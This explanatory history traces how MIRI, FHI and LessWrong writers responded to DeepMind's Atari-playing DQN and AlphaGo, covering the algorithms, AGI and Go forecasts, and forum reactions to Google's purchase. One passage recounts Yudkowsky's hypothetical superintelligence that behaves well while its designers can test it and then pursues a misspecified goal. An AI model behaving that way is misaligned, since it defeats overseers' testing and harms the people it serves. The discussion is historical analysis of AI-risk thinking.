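# How AI-risk writers reacted to deep reinforcement learning, from DeepMind's Atari player to AlphaGo

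## Who were these writers, and what had DeepMind built?

Between December 2013 and March 2016, the London company DeepMind presented two game-playing programs that became landmarks in artificial intelligence. The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Both programs used neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes these weights on data, whereas a conventional programmer would write rules by hand. Training neural networks with many layers is called deep learning. Both programs also used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

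These results mattered to a small circle of writers who had argued for years that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, might threaten humanity's survival. They wrote about timelines, which are estimates of when AGI will arrive, ideally given as probability distributions. They argued about whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, would be fast or slow, and whether it would happen inside one project or across many. Some also researched alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Many held that people should state their beliefs as probabilities and revise them when new evidence, such as the DeepMind results, comes in. They call such a revision an update.

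### MIRI, FHI and LessWrong

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI, decision theory and rationality, was its best-known author throughout the period. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director until 2015, when Nate Soares took over. In its early years MIRI worked on "friendly AI", which meant designing systems that would be safe by construction, and on predicting how fast technology would develop. By the time of the Atari results, its researchers were mostly doing mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making, which they later named agent foundations. They meant to apply this research to AI of any design, including neural networks.

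The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded and directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a research group at Oxford University from 2005 until April 2024. AI was at first only one of several risks that the group discussed, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving members. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human existence, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote often on AI forecasting, and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

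Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning, AI and the future. It grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI helped to start in November 2006 and that later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of FHI. LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* page lists the institute as an affiliate of both sites. People with these ties did not all share the same views; Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, had long disagreed about takeoff. Anybody could register on LessWrong, so a thread might include institute staff, programmers and students, each speaking only for themselves.

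Several of these people knew DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's name first appeared in public in August 2010, on a slide that Hassabis showed at the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference. Yudkowsky had started the conference in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Thiel met the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives a similar figure, £1.4 million of a first £2 million. In January 2011 Hassabis also spoke in Oxford at FHI's first conference devoted to AI, where guests received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

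Legg, a New Zealander whom Hassabis had met at University College London, shared the circle's main interest, and Hodson calls him "AGI-obsessed". The circle also had a financial link to DeepMind through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who held shares in the company. In 2014 Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk. Replying to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his investment fund had stayed out of the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company. These writers were therefore close to DeepMind, but knowing its founders is not evidence that any of them saw results before publication.

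### DQN, the Atari player

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) presented the first version of DQN. The program receives the picture on the screen and chooses one of the game's allowed moves. It then receives the next picture and a reward, the change in the score. Nobody tells it what a ball or a submarine is, and it has no access to the game's internal state.

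The method is a variant of Q-learning, an older algorithm that puts a number on every combination of situation and action. Let $s$ be the situation, $a$ an action and $r$ the reward that follows. Let $\gamma$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every time-step that it lies in the future. The optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest total of discounted future reward that any way of playing could gain, on average, after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A program that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. The values obey a rule with the name of the Bellman equation:

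$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what could happen next in the game. In words, the value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it.

For a simple game one could keep the values in a table and correct them with this equation until they stopped changing. Atari screens are far too varied for that, and a table would give no guidance on a screen that the program had never met. DeepMind's researchers therefore had a neural network estimate the values. Its estimate is $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, and training reduces a squared error:

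$$L_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i - Q(s,a;\theta_i)\right)^2\right], \qquad y_i = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{i-1})$$

The index $i$ counts training steps, $L_i$ is the loss, which training is meant to reduce, and $\theta_i$ are the current weights. The target $y_i$ is what the estimate should have been, judging by the reward received and the network's estimate of the next situation's value, computed with the previous weights $\theta_{i-1}$. The loss is an average over situations and actions from the program's own play.

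Suppose, for example, that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the network estimates the value of a paddle move at 5. The move earns 1 point, and the previous weights give the best next move a value of 6. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4 and the squared error is 1.96. Stochastic gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which moves the estimate from 5 towards 6.4. Over millions of these updates, the effect of a reward spreads backwards from the move that scored to the earlier moves that led to it.

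Q-learning with a neural network can be unstable because the target is partly the network's own guess, which moves as the network changes. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers in advance, so the targets stay fixed. Researchers in the 1990s had shown that the network's estimates could diverge, growing without limit instead of settling, and most of the field had turned to simpler linear methods with better guarantees of convergence. The backgammon program TD-Gammon had been the one famous success, but attempts to repeat it in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Stable training was therefore significant in itself. Mnih and colleagues could not prove that their method must converge, but they saw no divergence in any of their experiments.

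They gave much of the credit to experience replay. DQN stores each step of play as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and keeps the latest million records. At every training step it learns from 32 of them drawn at random, so it can use the same record many times. Records drawn at random also resemble each other less than neighbouring frames do. Random drawing also dampens a feedback loop. If the network comes to favour moving left, new experience will come mostly from the left side of the screen, and a program that learned only from new experience could get stuck there.

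The network is convolutional. It slides small filters across an image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere on the screen after learning it in one corner. DeepMind's researchers first shrank each frame to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels. They stacked the last four frames because a single frame often does not show what is happening. The first layer applies 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second applies 32 filters of 4 by 4. A third layer of 256 units combines the results, and the output layer gives one value for each available action, of which there are 4 to 18 depending on the game. The whole network has fewer than 700,000 weights. The program at first moved entirely at random so that it would try different actions. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves fell to one in ten, where it stayed for the rest of the 10 million frames of training.

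The 2013 paper covers seven games. The human scores in the table below are an expert player's median scores after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN, average | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
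| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It beat all earlier methods on six games but not on Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method with a hand-made object detector had scored higher in its best single attempt. DQN scored far below the human on Seaquest, Space Invaders and the pyramid-hopping game Q\*bert, which Mnih and colleagues said was because these games need strategies that extend over long stretches of time.

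The researchers used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for every game, with one small exception. DQN normally looked at every fourth frame, but the blinking lasers in Space Invaders were invisible at that rate, so for that game they used every third. They trained a fresh network for each game, however, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well. DeepMind had built a general method for training specialised players, which matters for anyone who wants to read the result as a step towards AGI.

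The second version appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015, after Google had bought the company, and covered 49 games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's summary for general readers, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported that DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half of the 49, it scored over 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. In Breakout, the program learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from there. Kumaran and Hassabis also noted that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched off experience replay.

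Scores on that percentage scale varied widely between games. On the 2013 scores, the same formula gives about 560% for Breakout and less than 6% for Seaquest. The title of the *Nature* paper refers to "human-level control", but the program was far better than people at some games and far worse at others.

### AlphaGo

Go is a game for two players who take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explained its difficulty for computers by estimating the number of possible sequences of play. If a game offers $b$ legal moves in a typical position and lasts $d$ moves, there are about $b^d$ sequences. For chess, $b$ is about 35 and $d$ about 80, which gives roughly $10^{124}$ sequences. For Go, they are about 250 and 150, which gives roughly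 $10^{360}$. No computer can search all the sequences in either game, so chess programs stop after some moves and score the position they have reached, but programmers had found no good way to score a position in Go.

The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo had reached the level of strong amateurs using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by sampling many possible continuations and exploring the promising ones further. DeepMind kept the search and added two kinds of neural network: a policy network to suggest moves worth considering, and a value network to estimate the chance of winning from a position.

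DeepMind's team first used human games to train a policy network, which takes in a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. They showed it 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online, and adjusted its weights to make the human player's move more probable. On positions it had not seen in training, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. Some of its inputs were features of the position that the designers had worked out by hand. These features improved prediction only a little, since a network given just the raw board and the recent moves still scored 55.7%, but small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength.

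Next came self-play. The researchers copied the policy network and let the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. They then changed its weights, written $\rho$, after the following rule:

$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the move $a_t$ it made in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ is the final result for the side to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The fraction is the direction of change in the weights that would make the move more likely. The weights shift in that direction for every move by the winning side and in the opposite direction for every move by the losing side. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong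 open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network takes a position and returns a single number that predicts who will win. The team first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

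During a real game, tree search brings these parts together. The search starts from the current position and runs many simulations, each of which walks down a growing tree of possible moves. At every branching it takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

In this formula, $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the earlier simulations that passed through move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network gave the move in advance, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. A move to which the policy network gave 40% gets a large bonus at first, but the bonus drops to a quarter of its size after three visits. After that, whether the search keeps choosing the move depends mainly on its average result.

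When a simulation reaches a position $s_L$ at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judges it in two ways. The value network gives its estimate $v_\theta(s_L)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the value network's weights. A much cruder but very fast policy also plays the game out to the end, which yields a result $z_L$. AlphaGo mixes the two:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda\, z_L$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the mixture, and an even split ($\lambda$ = 0.5) worked best. AlphaGo then uses the result $V(s_L)$ to update the average $Q$ of each move on the path. When time is up, it plays the move it has visited most often.

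AlphaGo relied more on human play than the popular picture of a self-taught machine suggests. The network trained to imitate people was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues supposed that this was because people consider a more varied range of good moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network still contributed by playing the games from which the value network learned. The 2016 version of AlphaGo thus depended on human examples, reinforcement learning and an older search technique, and a reader could take it as evidence for the power of any of the three.

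On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A larger version, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, won all five games against the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, on 5–9 October 2015. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before, and Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought this was at least a decade away. They published the results in *Nature* on 28 January 2016, almost four months after the match, so a forecast about computer Go made in December 2015, for example, was still a forecast unless the person making it already knew the result.

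AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016 for a prize of one million dollars. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) covers the match game by game. AlphaGo secured the match by winning the first three games. Lee won the fourth on 13 March with move 78, which the commentators called brilliant and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. AlphaGo won the fifth game, for a final score of 4–1. By then the program was stronger than the version in the January paper. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, DeepMind later rated the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739.

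### AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October 2017 Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced a version that used no human games. Starting with only the rules and random moves, it learned by playing against itself. A single network suggested moves and predicted the winner, and the program no longer used fast playouts to the end of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the search usually found better moves than the network alone suggested. They therefore trained the network to imitate the search, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

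In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that month, Yudkowsky described the new program as "built entirely out of neural nets with no handcrafted features". That leaves out the tree search, which DeepMind had kept. The final version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui.

### Dates

- **August 2010:** Hassabis presents DeepMind at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco.
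- **15 November 2010:** DeepMind's official founding.
- **December 2013:** DeepMind releases the first DQN paper, on seven Atari games.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **26 February 2015:** *Nature* publishes the second DQN paper, on 49 games.
- **5–9 October 2015:** AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0, without public announcement.
- **28 January 2016:** *Nature* publishes the AlphaGo paper, with the Fan Hui games.
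- **9–15 March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.
- **18 October 2017:** DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero.

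## What did they expect of neural networks, AGI and computer Go before these results?

### Yudkowsky's objections to neural networks

Yudkowsky's complaints about neural networks followed from the kind of AI he wanted people to build. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter written in 2006, he argued that intelligence must stop being a mystery and that researchers must create AI as "the exact application of an exact art". He thought the knowledge they needed was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and conventional AI. He expected a safe system to rewrite its own code many times, becoming more capable each time, and its goals would have to stay the same through every rewrite.

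Neural networks did not fit this plan. According to the chapter, users could not tell how a network reached its decisions, and the people who had refined neural networks had not been thinking about long-term safety. Yudkowsky also did not believe that anyone could add safety to a finished design. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with a stock of mature, powerful techniques that engineers could combine into an unsafe AI, but could not use for a safe one without redoing thirty years of work. To fear this, he must have thought that such techniques might succeed.

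Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an old story about army researchers who trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. The network correctly sorted photographs it had not seen in training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal. He applied it to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then pursue it. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligent machine with this goal might behave well for as long as its designers could test it, then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

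In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass only from input to output. He pointed out that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a system's goal from the means it uses to achieve it. Hibbard was right about the terms, but Yudkowsky's worry does not depend on them, because any goal that a machine learns from examples may fit only those examples.

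Yudkowsky also disputed the claim, long made by enthusiasts, that logical AI had failed because intelligence is not logical and that networks modelled on the brain would therefore succeed. He answered in a blog post of November 2008 that the failure of one technique is no evidence for another. He added that most artificial networks hardly resembled biology anyway, since they were just systems of numbers adjusted step by step to reduce an error function. He preferred a running robot he had seen at a seminar. Its builders had copied about twenty neurons from detailed biological study, given each its own equation, and understood how the whole network worked. In an essay the next month, reprinted in the book of his debate with Hanson on takeoff, he rejected the hope of building AI without understanding it. He argued that not knowing how a network solves a problem cannot be what makes the network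 good at solving it.

### Did he bet against them?

In March 2016, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* wrote that, given the latest results, Yudkowsky was "probably wrong to bet against" neural networks. Readers still argue about whether the commenter was right.

His writings from before DQN express a good deal of scorn for neural networks but don't clearly predict that they would fail. In the 2008 post he granted that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, worked well on many real problems. He noted that neural networks had not produced real AI in thirty years, but added that this alone did not justify any conclusion. He was far more definite about the older symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules. He believed it would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the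 moon, which is evidence against later recollections that he favoured it.

Still, he does not seem to have expected neural networks to get very far. "I'm no fan of neurons", he told a commenter under the same post. In 2007 he had mocked neural networks as an idea that outsiders had been calling revolutionary for three decades, and added, "Still no general intelligence."

The most useful evidence dates from 27 October 2013, less than two months before the Atari paper. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript of a meeting at which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended MIRI's plans to Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether Yudkowsky would build a friendly AI that included a hypothetical Google vision system that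 had learned statistically, as a neural network does. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to, provided that the system only supplied beliefs about the world and made no decisions. He added, "I'm not sure you can do very much with it." He would expect more of a system that saw the way people do, because much of the human cortex may run roughly the same procedure, so a method that reproduced human vision might well work on other tasks.

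Yudkowsky became more nervous as the discussion moved from perception to action. If a program tries out many ways of behaving in simulation and keeps whichever worked best in the last thousand trials, that behaviour might not keep working once conditions change, and becoming superintelligent would change them drastically. If the program could also modify itself, he thought people might need another fifty years of research to get anything useful out of it. He called the learning algorithms of 2013 basically fine at their existing level of power, but he would worry much more about the same algorithms on a moon-sized computer. Amodei doubted that opaque perception would make an AI dangerous, because an AI with an opaque perception module could learn to understand the module's limitations.

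At the same meeting, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy assembly of parts. He contrasted this with the design that people would choose if they thought about safety from the start. His remark bears directly on later claims that the DeepMind results took MIRI by surprise, because it shows that MIRI's director already considered machine learning a likely route to AGI. However, his kluge was a mixture of methods, and he did not single out neural networks.

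"Bet" is therefore a fair word for MIRI's choice of research, but less so for Yudkowsky's predictions. The research would be most useful if somebody could build AGI on principles that people understood. Another commenter in the 2016 thread made much the same distinction, replying that MIRI had always needed a design that it could predictably make friendly, even if that made it less capable. Yudkowsky did misjudge how soon neural networks would work, as he has since conceded, but he had put no probability on their success, so nobody can score his prediction.

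### When they expected AGI

Even the people who collected predictions of when AGI would arrive thought them unreliable. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), a joint FHI and MIRI study by Armstrong and Sotala, examined 95 predictions and found that the experts contradicted each other. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this on theoretical grounds, because people who forecast AGI get no feedback to learn from. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edited version of the collection, gives 2037 as the median year by which the forecasters thought AI more likely than not. Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, so the expected date had become later over time.

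Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, gave unusually precise forecasts. In a LessWrong interview in June 2011, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster. On 31 December 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. This distribution has a long tail to the right, so it allows for AGI to arrive much later than the most likely year but not much earlier. Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. DQN was a step towards such a system.

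The survey people in the circle cited most was by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were the participants in two conferences, the members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. They invited 549 people, and 170 answered. People who thought AGI was near may have been keener to reply, and one of the conferences was about AGI, so its participants were hardly a neutral sample.

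| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, median of all answers | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| The same survey, most-cited authors only | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Bostrom reported the results in *Superintelligence*. An online group read the book chapter by chapter in 2014, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* paired those pages with an article by MIRI's director.

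In *When will AI be created?*, Muehlhauser (2013) declined to name a year. He reviewed expert opinion and trend extrapolation, and had limited trust in either. He concluded in May 2013 that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Legg's forecast breaks the first limit, because 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 implies well over 70% by 2043. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent breaks neither. Muehlhauser's limits were so wide that a person could move their median by decades and stay within them, which makes it hard to say what sort of result should have changed his mind.

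AI-risk writers disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. In a forum exchange in 2013, Carl Shulman, who did research for both MIRI and FHI, put his median near the end of the century, and later gave it as 2083. He had looked at how fast software was improving in games, speech, vision and navigation. Big innovations did not seem to him to be coming much faster than before, and he thought the trends implied decades more work even on tasks far easier than AGI. Yudkowsky was astonished. He wrote that if AGI arrived as late as 2120 without any great catastrophe in the meantime, he would have to conclude that progress in computer chips had stopped early, that academic AI had stagnated, and that the machine-learning methods traders were developing had hit a limit, stayed secret or failed to generalise to AGI. He gave no median of his own in the exchange, but he evidently expected AGI well before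 2100. A plateau in machine learning would also have surprised him, which suggests that he had not written the field off.

Most of these forecasts estimated when AGI would come without assuming a particular way of building it. Muehlhauser later defended this approach in a study for Open Philanthropy, last updated in July 2016, arguing that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than which technical solution will get them there. DQN or AlphaGo could therefore convince someone that AGI would use neural networks without changing their forecast of when it would come.

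### The forecasts for Go

Forecasters could measure progress in computer Go by the programs' ranks. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. The upper amateur ranks are called dan. Katja Grace, a visiting researcher at MIRI, used these ranks to track three decades of progress in Go programs. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) also covered chess, logic problems, the factoring of large numbers, physics and scheduling software, and machine learning. MIRI (2013) announced the report on 2 August. Grace wanted to know whether algorithms improve smoothly or in jumps, since this might indicate how AI would progress once AI systems were doing the research themselves.

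Go programs had improved by about one stone a year. Zen19, a version of one of the best programs, gained close to one dan a year on the KGS server between 2009 and 2013. Older evidence was rougher. Until 2000, the Ing Cup competition offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a handicap. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and in another three years it did not improve at all. These irregularities averaged out over longer periods, and Grace concluded that progress in Go was fairly consistent on the scale of a few years.

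She also estimated how much of the improvement came from faster computers. The Elo scale turns a difference of $D$ rating points into the stronger side's chance of winning:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Experiments with several programs showed that doubling the computation added roughly 100 points in the middle of the range. With $D = 100$, the formula gives 64%, so a program should win nearly two-thirds of its games against a copy with half the computing power. Each further doubling added less. Grace judged that hardware accounted for around half of the yearly gain of one stone, which leaves about half a stone a year for better algorithms.

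Bostrom made the obvious extrapolation in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. Programs had been gaining about one dan a year, he wrote, and if this continued "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". The calculation behind such a forecast is a single division. If the best program is $g$ ranks below the champion and gains $r$ ranks a year, it catches up after

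$$T = \frac{g}{r}$$

years. With $r$ at 1 and $T$ at about 10, Bostrom must have supposed a gap of roughly ten ranks. He made the forecast conditional on the trend, and many Go programmers would have given a similar figure.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol twenty months later. If the test is beating the world's top-ranked player, AlphaGo met it in May 2017 by beating Ke Jie, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records. That was still less than three years into the expected decade.

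DeepMind's ratings show how abruptly AlphaGo broke the trend. In the January 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues rated Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs, at 1,929 and AlphaGo on a single machine at 2,890. They equated one amateur rank with about 230 points, so the gap was around four ranks, or four years of progress at the old rate. The version that beat Lee, at 3,739, was nearly eight ranks above Crazy Stone. The conversion is rough, especially above amateur level, but DeepMind had clearly made most of the progress Bostrom expected to take a decade in a very short time.

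More hardware during play cannot explain much of this jump. At Grace's figure of 100 points per doubling, an older program would have needed almost ten doublings, or roughly 800 times the computation, to gain 961 points. In practice it would have needed more, because the gains diminish. Running AlphaGo on the much larger cluster DeepMind used against Fan Hui raised its rating by only about 250 points. Most of the jump came from the policy and value networks, although training them had taken a great deal of computation.

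The forecast failed because $r$ did not stay constant. Grace had stated her assumption that the number of people working on a problem, even when unknown, probably stays about the same over a few years. That was a sensible description of computer Go in 2013, when individuals, pairs of programmers and university groups had written nearly all the programs. Then Google, one of the world's richest companies, took up the problem. The AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, who had Google's computers and a method that the older programs did not use. The thirty-year average did include one earlier change of method, the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search around 2006, so there was some reason to expect the next new idea to fit the same trend.

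Grace's report contained evidence about convolutional networks, the technique that would break the trend when AlphaGo used it for its policy and value networks. This evidence was in the chapter on machine learning, not the one on Go. She generally found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy there, and she quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had written in 2012 that software for vision and language tends to level off well below human ability. But she also quoted a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, about the ImageNet contest in image recognition. In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team had cut the error rate to 15%, when everyone else was at 25%. LeCun said that they had used his "good old convolutional net", trained for about a week on graphics chips.

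## How did they respond to the Atari results?

Fourteen months after Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, DeepMind published a paper on using one to play Atari games. Writers at MIRI, FHI and LessWrong published very little about it. In the year after the paper came out, none of them seems to have analysed the algorithm at length or announced a new AI timeline because of it. They wrote more about DeepMind after Google bought it in January 2014, but mostly about its new owner, its founders' attitude to AI risk, and an ethics board Google had promised to set up.

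AI-risk writers had access to technical information about the Atari player. In September 2014, a team that was trying to rebuild the program explained how it worked in Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games*. The team wrote that DeepMind's Atari paper was "almost the only thing we know about the company", but the paper was detailed enough for outsiders to start copying the program, so LessWrong's many programmers could have studied it too.

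### Google's purchase

LessWrong's main discussion of Google's purchase of DeepMind was a January 2014 thread titled *Google may be trying to take over the world*. The opening post did not mention Atari. The member who wrote it listed other companies Google had recently bought, such as the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and added that Google was now buying "Shane Legg's AGI startup". The member asked whether anybody had politely spoken to Google "about not killing all humans by sheer accident".

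Some members thought the purchase might make the world safer. One argued that if Google set DeepMind's programmers to work on self-driving cars, they would not be building a dangerous AGI. Another saw no reason why Google would waste their talents like that. Members then looked for evidence of Google's aims. One quoted its co-founder Larry Page, who had said in 2007 that some people at Google were really trying to build artificial intelligence on a large scale. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had named Google, and no other organisation, as a possible source of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI would improve itself faster and faster. Yudkowsky had been more cautious, saying that as far as he knew, Google was still doing speculative work on basic algorithms and was not trying to build AGI within five years.

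One commenter, almost certainly Muehlhauser, did judge DeepMind's technical work. Muehlhauser was then MIRI's executive director and posted as "lukeprog". When a member cited lukeprog's October 2012 remark that Google did not even have an AGI team, the commenter answered, "Not that I know of, anyway." He added that DeepMind had long-term AGI ambitions and was working on game AI as an intermediate step, which he called "probably more relevant progress toward AGI than, say, OpenCog", an open-source project that aimed to build AGI.

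Muehlhauser's verdict was favourable but vague. He did not mention neural networks or reinforcement learning, or say how much progress the Atari program represented. Doing better than OpenCog was also faint praise if he thought little of that project. The comment shows that Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, knew about DeepMind's game-playing work and took it seriously, but not whether it changed his timeline.

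### The ethics board

According to press reports at the time, DeepMind had insisted on the ethics board before it agreed to the sale. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that the board was to oversee DeepMind's research as it drew closer to achieving AI. He reported a second condition, that nobody could ever use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence.

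In the January thread, one member called the news of the board a relief. Another suspected that it would deal with ordinary business ethics, such as keeping drug companies' payments from biasing medical search results. A third imagined harder cases, such as a search engine that directs traffic and might have to send drivers down a congested road so that an ambulance could get through. An outside machine-learning researcher, whom the thread quoted from the technology site Re/code, thought the idea premature and self-important.

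As Muehlhauser remembered it, DeepMind had been considering an ethics board before Google bought it, so Google's board might just continue that plan. He also reported that FHI had spoken to DeepMind about safety standards "a while back", and concluded that the company was not totally closed to the subject. He had not spoken to the board himself and did not know how serious it was. If FHI's staff were discussing safety with DeepMind in private, their public writing is an incomplete record of what they thought of its work.

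The members also argued about whether Google understood the risk. One, who did not share MIRI's views but wanted an independent judgement of them, suggested that Google send its brightest people to talk to MIRI for two weeks and have each write a report on whether to accept MIRI's position or ignore it. A critic compared this to asking the physicists at CERN to spend two weeks with an amateur who thinks their particle collider will create a black hole. The first member replied that the collider had at least had independent safety reviews, and that AI deserved the same. The critic answered that people had to earn such a hearing by achieving something notable, such as an AI project that "plays some game really well". By this standard DeepMind's founders had earned a hearing and MIRI had not, but the critic did not ask what the game-playing program might lead to.

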